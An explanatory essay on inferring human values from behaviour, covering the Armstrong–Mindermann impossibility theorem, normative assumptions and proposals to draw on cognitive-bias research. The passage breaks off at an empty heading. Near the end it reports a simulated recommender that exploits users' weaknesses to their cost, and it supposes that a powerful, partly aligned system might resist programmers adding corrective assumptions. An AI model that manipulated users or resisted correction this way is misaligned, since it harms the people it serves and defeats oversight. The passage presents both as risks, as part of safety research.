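# Using Psychology's Findings on Cognitive Bias to Infer What People Value

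## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

Reward inference means working backwards from what people do, or from the judgements they give, to what they value. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the goals that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. Nobody has managed to write down what people care about, and *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of an enormous number when it has the data. But people make mistakes, and a program that treats every action as evidence of a preference will learn the mistakes along with the preferences. One proposal for preventing this is to supply the program with psychology's findings on human error.

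Suppose Mara's canteen offers cake or fruit for dessert. She takes cake when she chooses at the counter, but ticks fruit when she fills in an order form the day before. One colleague might conclude that she really wants fruit but gives in to temptation when she sees the cake. Another might conclude that she likes cake, and ticks fruit because of how she wants people to see her. Both explanations fit all her choices.

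Four terms help to distinguish such accounts. A *reward function* is a numerical description of how good each outcome is for a person, and it formally represents her preferences or values. A *policy* specifies what she would do in every situation, including those she never meets. A *planner* is the process, rational or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. A *bias* is a systematic way in which the planner departs from the best pursuit of the reward function. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. Someone watching Mara sees parts of π and wants to know R.

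Knowing π is enough for a program that only has to order dessert exactly as Mara would. A good deal of work on inverse reinforcement learning aims at this kind of imitation, which can at best match human performance. A machine meant to make better choices for Mara than she makes herself needs R on its own, without the flaws in how she chooses.

### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Most work on reward inference does allow for mistakes, in one particular form. The standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

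P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes option a, V(a) is its value to her, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random. If cake is worth one unit more than fruit, she takes cake 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3.

Errors under this rule don't systematically favour any particular option. The rule always gives the worse of two options a probability below one half, so it can represent someone who makes occasional mistakes, but not someone who usually takes the worse option. Suppose Mara chooses cake over fruit on nine visits to the counter out of ten. The rule then gives exp(β × (V(cake) − V(fruit))) = 9, so the difference in value is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β, which is positive for every β above zero. If Mara actually values fruit more, the learner has the sign wrong, and more observations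 of the same pattern will only strengthen the wrong inference.

Adding the order forms does not fix this. If Mara picks fruit on nine forms in ten, and one value per dessert has to explain equal numbers of forms and counter visits, the best fit is that she has no preference.

### Five readings of the same behaviour

Searching for a planner and a reward function together, so that the learner infers a person's flaws as well as their values, also fails. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The problem remains even when the learner has the person's complete policy π, which includes what they would do in situations that never arise. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with that policy when p(R) = π, and too many pairs meet this condition for the policy to identify the right one.

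Mara's two habits are enough to show that behaviour alone does not reveal what people value. Her policy is to choose cake at the counter and fruit on the form. The last column of the table shows what a machine would serve her if it maximised the reward function in each row.

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | What the machine serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Fruit 1, cake 0, in both situations | Takes the higher reward on the form; takes cake at the counter whatever the reward | Fruit both times |
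| Fully rational | 1 for cake at the counter, 1 for fruit on the form, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest reward | Cake at the counter, fruit on the form |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for cake at the counter, −1 for fruit on the form, 0 otherwise | Takes the lowest reward | Fruit at the counter, cake on the form |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Does what Mara does, whatever the reward | Anything |
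| Tempted, negated | Fruit −1, cake 0, in both situations | Takes the lower reward on the form; takes cake at the counter whatever the reward | Cake both times |

Every row yields the same policy, but the recommendations in the right-hand column cover every possible combination of desserts. The tempted planner follows the reward on the form, where fruit scores higher, and gives in to cake at the counter. The fully rational planner picks the option with the higher reward in each situation, which always matches Mara's choice because that reward function was copied from her behaviour. The anti-rational planner picks the option with the lower reward, but the signs in its reward function are also reversed, so its choices are the same. The indifferent planner makes Mara's choices regardless of the reward function. The last row negates both the planner and the reward function of the first. The planner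 now seeks what scores lower, and fruit now scores lower, so Mara still ticks fruit on the form and takes cake at the counter.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner is the biggest obstacle to inferring values from behaviour, because it is compatible with any reward function. If a reward for standing on one leg replaced the zeros, the pair would still predict Mara's behaviour perfectly. Even complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. The earlier post *Humans have no values* takes its title from this conclusion.

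This half of the result was not quite new. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, pointed out in a published review (2018) that Everitt and colleagues had proved much the same theorem in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt. The referee thought the real novelty was in what the paper does next.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

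When several explanations fit the same facts, the usual tie-breaker is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. This rule makes learning possible despite many other impossibility results of this type, and it could help here too if the sensible row of the table were simpler than the odd ones. To check, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A learner using this version of the razor halves its initial confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit of program length.

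Suppose the shortest program that produces any compatible pair, sensible or not, is K bits long. With one more instruction, the program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to produce π. Each degenerate pair can then be built from π with a little more code. The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores its input and returns π. The fully rational pair has a reward of 1 for an action if π picks it and 0 otherwise, and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair negates that reward and has a planner that takes the action with the lowest reward.

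Each of the three therefore has a program of at most K + c bits, where c is the length of those few instructions and does not grow with the complexity of the person. If c were ten bits, the learner's initial probability for a degenerate pair would be at least about a thousandth of its probability for the simplest pair. No observation would change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

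Negating both halves of a sensible pair adds even less complexity. Whatever the right account of Mara is, this takes only two minus signs, so "she prefers fruit" and "she prefers cake" are about equally simple.

The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair has a very long program, and how to define a reasonable language is an old open problem. But the result requires only that a few basic operations, such as taking a maximum or flipping a sign, be short to write.

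Changing the measure of simplicity does little to solve the problem either. The paper sketches a proof that counting running time as well as length leaves the degenerate pairs in place, if planners can take a reward function's code as input. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's allows the rational one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids that treat the person as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

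So far the argument shows only that the razor does not exclude the bad pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that it favours them, because any account of a person that people would accept as reasonable is much more complex. They argue for this claim but do not prove it, and the paper labels it a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable account contains a great deal of information about errors. For example, in an experiment that Ariely and colleagues reported in 2004, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A reasonable account of those buyers has to include how large the shift is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which buyers are prone to it. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Under the fully rational pair, for instance, the shortfall from the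 best choice is always zero.

They add that people disagree about which choices are rational. Judgements differ between and within cultures, and Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that some participants changed their minds about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, after hearing an argument. Any split of behaviour into a planner and a reward therefore depends on someone's judgements about what is rational, as well as on the behaviour itself.

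This argument shows that the reasonable account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest recipe for the behaviour, which is itself very complicated. Perhaps the shortest way to generate Mara's policy uses something like her actual wants and weaknesses, in which case the degenerate pairs, each of which has to contain a copy of π, would be slightly more complex. The best reply is that some short procedure would then extract a person's errors from her behaviour, and people have thought about human rationality for a very long time without finding one. That is moderate evidence. (The NeurIPS referee called the corresponding assumption in the draft unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading an explanation of it.) Even if the true account were simpler by a few bits, that would offer little protection, and the account with both signs reversed would still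 be almost as simple as the true one.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but a tie of this kind does not matter to a physicist who only wants to make predictions. A tie between reward functions does matter, because somebody intends to have a machine maximise them. A commenter on the post gives two examples. One learner sees a person drink coffee every morning and infers that she would rather not drink it, but cannot wake up without it. Another learner notes that if the same person tried heroin, she would then behave like someone who wants it, and infers that her present abstinence is a mistake. Each inference can fit all her behaviour if the learner pairs it with a suitable model of her irrationality.

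### What the result leaves standing

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree, so the theorem is no reason for a general doubt that one person can know another's mind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. The theorem no longer prevents a learner from inferring values once it has assumptions of this kind, and they hope that a minimal set would let it infer the rest from enough data.

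The theorem also concerns only behaviour, not the reasoning behind it. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself, and call so that he can win big, having judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but examining the procedure she followed would distinguish them, provided that a part labelled "estimate from the cards" really does that.

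That proviso is a serious one. In a short online talk, Armstrong drew an agent as a diagram in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action, and observed that someone given the diagram without its labels could swap the two. *Humans have no values* gives a starker example. An agent's entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing a second button. Even someone who knows the whole program can't tell whether the switch represents coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys. Looking inside an agent therefore rules out some interpretations of its values, but choosing among the rest requires further assumptions.

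### The information argument

Armstrong later gave a shorter argument for the same conclusion in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, or even the complete policy, so nobody can deduce them from the policy without information from elsewhere.

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates this with a chocolate auction. A bidder values his favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30, and before each sale the announcer mentions a random number, which pulls the bid up or down. One possible bidder prefers milk chocolate and suffers from anchoring. Another prefers milk chocolate, has no bias, and enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. A third prefers dark chocolate, suffers from anchoring, and also reacts to words, so that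 the description "sweet" adds €10 to his bid for milk and "sour" takes €10 off his bid for dark. Armstrong describes six such bidders, who all make identical bids. Picking one out of six takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not provide.

A further experiment could help distinguish a biased bidder from one who enjoys echoing numbers, but only with some prior assumptions. The experimenter could let the bidder choose the number that the announcer reads. A bidder who enjoys echoing numbers might ask for a low one, to save money while pleasing himself. A biased bidder who knows his weakness might ask for the figure he means to bid. These choices separate the two only if the observer already believes that bidders want money, pursue it with some competence, and either know about anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Without those beliefs, the observer can add another reward,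 this time for choosing that particular number, and still treat the bidder as fully rational.

A commenter on the information argument objected that human behaviour holds a lot of information. Describing someone as an agent with beliefs and preferences treats most of the detail in their behaviour as irrelevant, but what the learner lacks might be somewhere in that detail. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want" already explains all of that behaviour, and is strictly simpler than any explanation with biases in it. The main point seems right, because extra detail gives the rational account more to fit but never contradicts it. However, "strictly simpler" goes too far. The paper proves that the rational account comes within a few bits of the simplest one, but only conjectures that it is simpler than the sensible account.

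A different form of the objection still has some force, because the learner may need only a little information beyond the data. If a million programs of acceptable length all generate the same policy, about twenty bits are enough to single one out. A learner with those bits could infer nearly everything else from the data. The theorem does not establish how many bits are needed in practice, or how hard they are to write down.

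### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, since they encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Programmers put them into systems without noticing. In Armstrong's example, a clickbait filter removes an item that the programmer says is obviously not clickbait. The programmer patches this as a bug, but the filter's result had conflicted with the programmer's own values. People can also adopt normative assumptions openly. One candidate, from the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, is to treat everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The same discussion notes that this assumption could also be wrong, since people may ask to be free from an AI's influence when they would have done better to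 let it argue with them about what they care about.

A normative assumption is one that nobody can derive from behaviour, and that favours one split into planner and reward function over another that predicts the same behaviour. Two such assumptions would settle Mara's case. The first is that she picks what is better for her on the order form, which rules out the indifferent, anti-rational and negated readings. The second is that a dessert's worth to her does not depend on whether she orders it on paper or at the counter, which rules out the fully rational reading. Together they imply that she would rather have fruit. Someone who kept the second assumption but trusted the counter over the form would conclude, just as consistently, that she would rather have cake.

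## The proposal to take the missing assumptions from psychology

Two assumptions were enough to settle which dessert Mara wants. A machine that advised people on their work, money and health would need many more, and some of them seem too obvious to write down. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions are needed to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences (perhaps by ranking moral values above tastes), to idealise those preferences (by removing unconscious prejudices, for example), and to extend them to situations nobody has met before. Gorman and Armstrong think writing the full list by hand would be "prohibitively complex".

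Psychologists have already stated some of the missing assumptions. When they report an experiment on cognitive bias, they describe what the participants did and say which part of it was a mistake. The judgment that it was a mistake is a normative assumption. The proposal is to take the assumptions from these reports. Researchers can translate the findings into formulas, one bias at a time, and build the formulas into the learner, or they can give the learner the research itself and tell it to treat what it reads as roughly true.

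### Translating findings by hand

The older form of the proposal is to translate psychology's findings into formulas by hand. In *What does an imperfect agent want?*, Armstrong (2016) sorted the ways of establishing human preferences into four rough categories: "assume true", "best fit", "proxy measures" and "modelled irrationality". Under "assume true", for instance, the learner assumes that a person has access to her real reward function and acts to maximise it. Formulas for biases belong under "modelled irrationality".

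An early example is *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015), which modifies a method called Bayesian inverse planning. In the standard method, the learner gives every candidate reward function an initial probability, works out what an ideal planner would do under each, and raises the probability of the candidates that fit the person's choices. The paper replaces the ideal planner with one that can hold false beliefs and can be inconsistent over time, making a plan and then abandoning it. Evans and his colleagues drew on the psychological literature for these patterns, according to an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

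A much simpler formula would do for Mara. Suppose a researcher believes, from experiments on temptation, that the sight of cake adds a bonus b to its value when she chooses, though she enjoys it no more for that. If she follows each habit nine times in ten, as before, and β = 1 in the Boltzmann rule, the forms give

V(fruit) − V(cake) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

and the counter gives

V(cake) + b − V(fruit) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

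so b is about 4.4, and the learner concludes that fruit is worth 2.2 more to her. Now it can use both habits, where a learner without the bonus could only average them into indifference. But a researcher who thought that she ticks fruit to impress people could put a bonus of 4.4 on fruit in the forms instead, fit the data equally well, and conclude that cake is worth 2.2 more. The formula makes the researcher's judgement usable, and the judgement has to come from somewhere else.

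The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already explained in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* why he expected this kind of work to be difficult. He simplifies the problem by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find some reasonable representation of some reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version completely unsolved, and he thinks it would remain very hard even if the person lived in a toy universe and made only simple decisions.

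Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because a machine that is to do more than imitate Mara needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard and which to keep. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had used very simple error models, such as noise in the observations or Boltzmann-style random errors. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suspects that any principled account of what the brain is optimising would give something like reproductive success, which would not tell us what Mara values. He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

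Formulas from psychology partly answer this objection. A planner with false beliefs and weak resolve is a better error model than noise, and Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another. He worries about tasks like designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Many errors operate together in such tasks, and a researcher who has written formulas for five of them still lacks one for the sixth. However, his comparison with a complete model of behaviour is an unproven judgement, and it could be too pessimistic if a few large biases account for most of what matters, since he asks only for a reasonable approximation.

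### Telling a learner to read the research

A learner might also acquire the error model through training, so that nobody has to write it. Christiano thinks ordinary machine learning can't do this, because it trains a model to predict more accurately, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which human decisions are good. A psychology paper contains an expert's verdict on the behaviour it describes, so the second form of the proposal can instead judge an error model by whether it agrees with such verdicts.

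A podcast page, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes a research agenda in which people supply the right assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inference. Armstrong's post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that people might need to supply very little. If an AI already understands what human concepts mean, it could be enough to say "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". That instruction contains very little information. It only specifies how to treat the research, which contains nearly all of what the AI needs.

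A commenter pointed out that the post's readers are themselves intelligences who understand human concepts, and asked whether the instruction would lead them to the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but that it should get them much closer than other approaches and might be refined.

Armstrong made the idea more concrete later in 2021. People's judgements of each other contain the assumptions that a learner lacks, but these are hard for a machine to extract from daily life. It would have to recognise that someone had acted, that a second person was reacting, that the reaction was a judgement of the act as irrational, and that this judgement was the correct label for the act. A psychology paper puts most of this information in one document. The paper on how social security numbers shifted what people would pay for goods contains the procedure, the prices, and a comment that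 the prices reveal an irrational habit of judgement.

He proposed training a language model, a program that learns to predict text, to write the comments from only the procedure and the results. He had GPT-3 or a successor in mind. If this worked, the model could also comment on experiments that nobody has run. For example, someone could describe the canteen counter and the order form, and the model would write the discussion that a psychologist might have written about Mara.

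The exercise suits machine-learning researchers, as intended. *Research projects*, a post in the same series as this idea, sets three criteria for its subprojects: the problem should be in terms familiar to conventional machine learning, it should interest people in that field, and its solution should extend to the larger questions of AI safety. Predicting a paper's discussion from its results easily meets the first two, since the predictions can be checked against the published discussion.

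The training alone can't meet the third, because it only connects text to other text. A machine also has to connect real situations to descriptions of them, and words such as "bias" and "preference" to their meanings. Armstrong expected connecting situations to descriptions to be trickier, especially for hypothetical situations, but he thought that training on people's descriptions could teach it. For connecting words to meanings, he thought it would be enough to point out that "biases" means biases and "preferences" means preferences.

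This seems too optimistic. If a model writes "bias" wherever a psychologist would, it has learned to predict a word, and telling it what the word means helps only if it already has the concept. Programmers could avoid this problem by using a fixed rule to connect the model's labels to the machine's goals, so that the machine ignores any effect labeled a bias. The machine would then need no deeper understanding, but its behavior would depend on the labels remaining correct in situations unlike any in the psychology journals.

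The reason to trust the verdicts is that people widely share them. *Three anchorings* compares three sales of chocolate. In the first, buyers hear an arbitrary number, and it shifts what they will pay. Almost everyone agrees that this is a bias, and nobody claims that buyers value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. In the second, one vendor is polite and the other very rude, and the post predicts that buyers will pay the polite one more. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is a bias, since the vendor's manners don't change the chocolate but may matter in a social exchange. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and the difference in price plainly expresses a preference. In all three, one detail changes and the price changes with it, so the agreement about the first and third must come from something people share that isn't in the prices.

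For Christiano's objection, this means that the second form gives training a target but brings back the problem of imitation, because the learner now imitates psychologists' judgments instead of people's behaviour. A perfect model of those judgments would identify mistakes only as well as psychologists do, and would share their blind spots. This limit is milder than the limit on imitating behaviour, because people often recognise a mistake that they go on making. It is more serious for Christiano's example of designing a city, where there may be no experiment close enough to supply a verdict, so the learner would have to extrapolate.

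### How a few labels might unlock a library

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) examines whether a learner can extrapolate in this way. Armstrong treats a person's beliefs as a third element alongside preferences and biases, and he takes the impossibility theorem to mean that anything a learner can extract from a policy by simple methods will typically be a mixture of the three. For example, principal component analysis is a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. If it were applied to someone's policy, each resulting component should contain some preferences, some beliefs and some biases.

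That reading goes a little beyond the theorem, which implies that a learner could not know it had found a pure preference. The theorem leaves open the possibility that some simple patterns in behaviour correspond to pure preferences. The difference matters because the optimistic scenario needs such patterns to exist and uses labels to identify them.

In that scenario, programmers give the learner a small set D of labelled statements. Armstrong's examples are that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often don't think of courses of action they have never seen. Some of D may enter without the programmers noticing, as with the clickbait filter. The learner generalises from D and forms three categories, which Armstrong writes as preferences\*, beliefs\* and biases\*. The asterisks signal that these categories may differ from what people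 mean by the words. If all goes well, they differ only slightly, and the learner can pick out the patterns in a person's policy that belong to each.

This seems contradictory, because D is small by design and separating preferences from biases may take a great deal of information. Armstrong answers that D lets the learner use a much larger body of text, D′, which includes psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Once the learner has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can begin to use what people have written about preferences. For example, it can learn something about jobs and regret from a novel in which a character regrets taking a job. As its categories improve, it should also get better at recognising which sentences are lies, metaphors or exaggerations.

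D′ alone would not be enough, however much of it the learner had. The theorem applies to text as well as to other behaviour, since writing is something that people do. One of the simplest explanations of a person and everything she has written is still that she is always rational and that her sentences are *speech acts*, things she does with words to achieve something. People already read a dishonest politician's promises as moves that reveal little about what he will do. A learner could read the whole of psychology like this. It would correctly predict that a certain paper will contain the sentence "this effect is a bias", but it would have no reason to treat the effect as a bias, even if it also had the policies of every human being.

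### Why the literature cannot explain itself

The same difficulty arises with a single quotation. Armstrong cites a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Read literally, the line ranks three states of the world by how good they are. A sensible reader would first ask whether the quotation is genuine, who Herodotus was, whether his experience is relevant, and how wars and people's preferences have changed since. To answer these questions, the reader relies on an understanding of what preferences are and which beliefs and biases people tend to have, so a learner would already need that understanding to gain it from the quotation.

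Psychology papers are clearer than Herodotus, but they are written for people. Psychologists assume their readers know that a participant wants to keep her money and that a random number has no bearing on the quality of chocolate, so they don't explain these things. A learner that doesn't share these assumptions can only treat a paper as more human behaviour to predict.

This circularity rules out using the literature with no starting point. It is a much weaker objection to combining D and D′, because D is meant to break the circle. It is still disputed whether a D that people could realistically write would be enough.

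In the pessimistic scenario, biases do not form one kind of thing. Racial bias, hindsight bias (thinking after an event that it was predictable), the illusion of control and naive realism (the belief that one sees the world just as it is) look quite different from anchoring and from one another, while anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Armstrong concludes that some biases may resemble preferences more than biases in general resemble each other. He finds this plausible because the brain often reuses its parts. For example, the moral preference for purity draws on the emotion of disgust. A learner that sorted biases and preferences by similarity could easily group anchoring with a liking for milk chocolate and put racial bias in a different group.

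Preferences\* would then contain some biases and beliefs, and would match real preferences only near the labelled examples. Programmers could add labels wherever they noticed a mistake, which would slightly widen the area where the learner was accurate, but it would still make large errors outside that area. A machine that acts on what it has learned would have trouble staying inside it, because a search for outcomes that score highly on preferences\* can lead far from anything the programmers thought to label.

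### Why more intelligence would not help

Armstrong argues that intelligence alone would not let a machine work out what its programmers meant. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Even AIXI would misclassify images if its training labels were wrong, or if it had too few examples to settle the ambiguous cases. Suppose D labels anchoring on a number as a bias and a taste for good chocolate as a preference. One rule that fits both labels counts any influence from outside the chocolate as a bias. Another counts an influence as a bias only if people would disown it once they noticed it. The two rules can classify the rude vendor's influence differently. A cleverer learner would find more such rules and predict people's purchases better, but it would not learn from either which rule to use.

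Intelligence could still help a good deal under certain assumptions. How most people would classify the rude vendor is an empirical question, and a more capable learner should answer it more accurately. If D also included the assumption that people's answers are correct, better predictions would lead to better categories. This works only to the extent that people have stable answers, and in the pessimistic scenario they often don't, because the three categories are neither well defined nor well separated.

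People read each other's preferences quickly and fairly well, which suggests that the task isn't very hard. Armstrong considers the possibility that they do this with a dedicated part of the mind, which he calls the human agency interpreter and which is roughly what psychologists call theory of mind. It may work largely by projecting one's own beliefs and preferences onto the other person. If a learner could find this interpreter using a few examples and the Wikipedia article on theory of mind, it could use a copy to separate anyone's preferences from their biases. But if the interpreter is mixed up with the rest of the brain, a few examples will not isolate it, and the learner would already need a theory of mind to find it.

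In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested that a learner could use fewer labels if it compared what people do with what they approve of. People sometimes disapprove of their own actions. For instance, they put more weight on immediate rewards when they act than when they say what they would like. If the same preferences produce both actions and approvals, a difference between the two must come from a bias in at least one of them. The learner could therefore locate some biases without a label for each. Martin thought the method might help even with racial bias, which people can show in their actions and reject on reflection.

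For Mara, this method would confirm that something is distorting either what she does at the counter or what she says about it, but it wouldn't identify which to believe. It would also miss any bias that affects actions and approvals equally, such as a prejudice that a person is happy to defend. Martin accepted that some labels would still be necessary and regarded how many the method would save as an empirical question.

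### What else a system could do with knowledge of human error

Gorman and Armstrong warn that a learner which understood human error could use that knowledge to exploit people rather than to correct for their errors. If a system wants something from someone and knows only what she values, it has to offer her a decent trade. If it knows only her irrationalities, it can get what it wants only by exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore hold that a system of limited power whose goals differ from ours should know as much as possible about people's preferences, less about their policy and least about their irrationalities.

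To illustrate this, they simulated a video recommender whose only goal was that the user should watch each day's video to the end. Every day it picked one of 1,000 videos. Five numbers between 0 and 1 described how a video stood on things the user might care about, such as genre and storyline, and five more described its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each simulated user had five matching numbers for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks. The probability of watching to the end was

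exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gained 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, and zero from doing something else instead. A video was therefore worth her time only if Δ_R² was below 0.1, and the tricks gave her nothing.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew both tastes and weaknesses got its video watched about 77% of the time, and the user's average reward was about −2.4. A comparison system that always chose the video closest to the user's tastes got it watched only about 46% of the time, but the user's average reward was about +3.

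A rough calculation explains the loss. A 77% chance of watching means the two squared distances sum to about 0.26. Tastes and tricks enter the formula in the same way, so each should contribute about 0.13, just over the break-even point. The user therefore loses about 3 points per video watched, or 2.4 a day when she watches 77% of them. Whether she loses or gains depends on how much her alternative activities are worth. If the reward for watching were 20 − 100Δ_R², the same recommender would leave her about 5 points better off, though the system that followed her tastes would still do better, with a gain of 7 or 8 points.

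Two other recommenders started with information about only the users' tastes or only their weaknesses. They were equally good at getting videos watched, again because of the symmetry in the formula, but the one that started with the tastes did users less harm at first. As it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, its choices got worse for them, while the other's choices got better. Both moved towards the behaviour of the recommender that had both kinds of information from the start.

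The simulation supports the warning only in part. Gorman and Armstrong built in the assumption that tricks raise viewing without benefiting anyone, so it is no surprise that a recommender designed to maximise viewing uses them. They also describe the system that followed the user's tastes as omniscient, and its knowledge did no harm because it had a different goal. The danger therefore comes from combining knowledge of biases with a goal that conflicts with the user's interests. Gorman and Armstrong reply that every system has such a goal for a while. Programmers will probably have to find the right normative assumptions by trial and error, and until they finish, the system isn't fully aligned with anyone's values. If it becomes powerful in the meantime, it may try to stop them from adding the remaining assumptions.

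Gorman and Armstrong recommend that AI systems learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, adds that the preferences should be labelled as preferences. This is a change of emphasis from his proposal of the year before, which focused mainly on extracting biases from papers. Gorman and Armstrong still hold that a machine can't learn values without labelled examples, but their recommendation favours examples of what people want over examples of how they go wrong.

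Such a choice of labels would only delay the problem. A learner with knowledge of what Mara wants can infer her mistakes from what she orders, just as the recommender with knowledge of its users' tastes went on to discover their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong also expect that the change could be sudden. A system may hold a large store of academic publications and user data but have no way to connect them to the world. If it gains one, its power over people could jump. In another run of the simulation, they gave the recommender one true fact about the user's tastes or weaknesses each time she rejected a video. It began no better than an uninformed system and soon came close to the fully informed one. If a small D did allow a learner to use the psychological literature, the learner could make a similar jump, and it would learn how to manipulate people at about the same time as it learned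 what they want.

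## From a psychological finding to a formal assumption

A typical psychology paper reports that the experimenters changed one thing, that the average answers of two groups differed, and that a certain mental process would explain the difference. A program that infers values needs a rule that gives the probability of each choice for any values a person might have and any situation she might be in. Either a researcher has to translate the finding into such a rule by hand, or a trained model has to extract it. The experiments on social security numbers and prices are a good test of how hard this is, because their effects are large and the bias looks simple.

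### What the experimenters did and found

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In the first, 55 students in a business-school course looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. The average shop price was about $70. For each product, a student first said whether she would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then stated the most she would pay. Each student could end up buying one product based on her answers, and the rules of the sale made it in her interest to state her true maximum.

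Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57% to 107% higher, depending on the product, than students with below-median numbers. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students priced the products sensibly relative to one another, but the general level of their prices depended on an arbitrary number.

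Because the students might not have known the products well, the later experiments used an unpleasant noise, which people heard before saying how much money they would want for hearing it again. In a group of 132, those who had first considered an offer of 10¢ asked for 39.82¢ on average, those who had considered 50¢ asked for 59.60¢, and those who had considered no offer asked for 43.87¢. The gap did not close over nine rounds. It also persisted when the noises and payments were ten times as large, and in an auction where students could see each other's bids. In the last experiment, people chose between the noise and a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar, with no money involved. They put up with 82 seconds of noise after a question that mentioned one minute, but 162 seconds after a question that mentioned three.

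Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person's first valuation of something is malleable and that she then keeps her later valuations consistent with it. They propose no mechanism for the anchoring and say they don't need to choose among the existing ones for their purposes. A learner that infers what people value does need to choose one.

### A formula for anchoring

The learner needs a function P(a | R, s, θ), which gives the probability that a person takes option a, given her reward function R, the situation s, and parameters θ that set how strong the bias is. The learner also needs information about how θ varies between people and in which situations the bias operates.

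For anchoring, the simplest candidate is a weighted average:

stated price = (1 − w) × true value + w × anchor

Suppose that w is 0.3, and that Mara, whose number ends in 80, states a price of $38 for the keyboard. Then

38 = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × 80

so 0.7 × V = 14, and the keyboard is worth $20 to her. A learner that took her price at face value would nearly double that. (The formula and these numbers are an illustration, and come from no experiment.)

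A price is not yet a choice probability. If a shop now offers Mara the keyboard at $30, the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2 per dollar gives

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × (38 − 30))) ≈ 83%

With her true value of $20 instead of the anchored $38, the probability would be about 12%. This step also assumes that the number that changed her stated price affects what she does in a shop.

### Fitting the formula to the data

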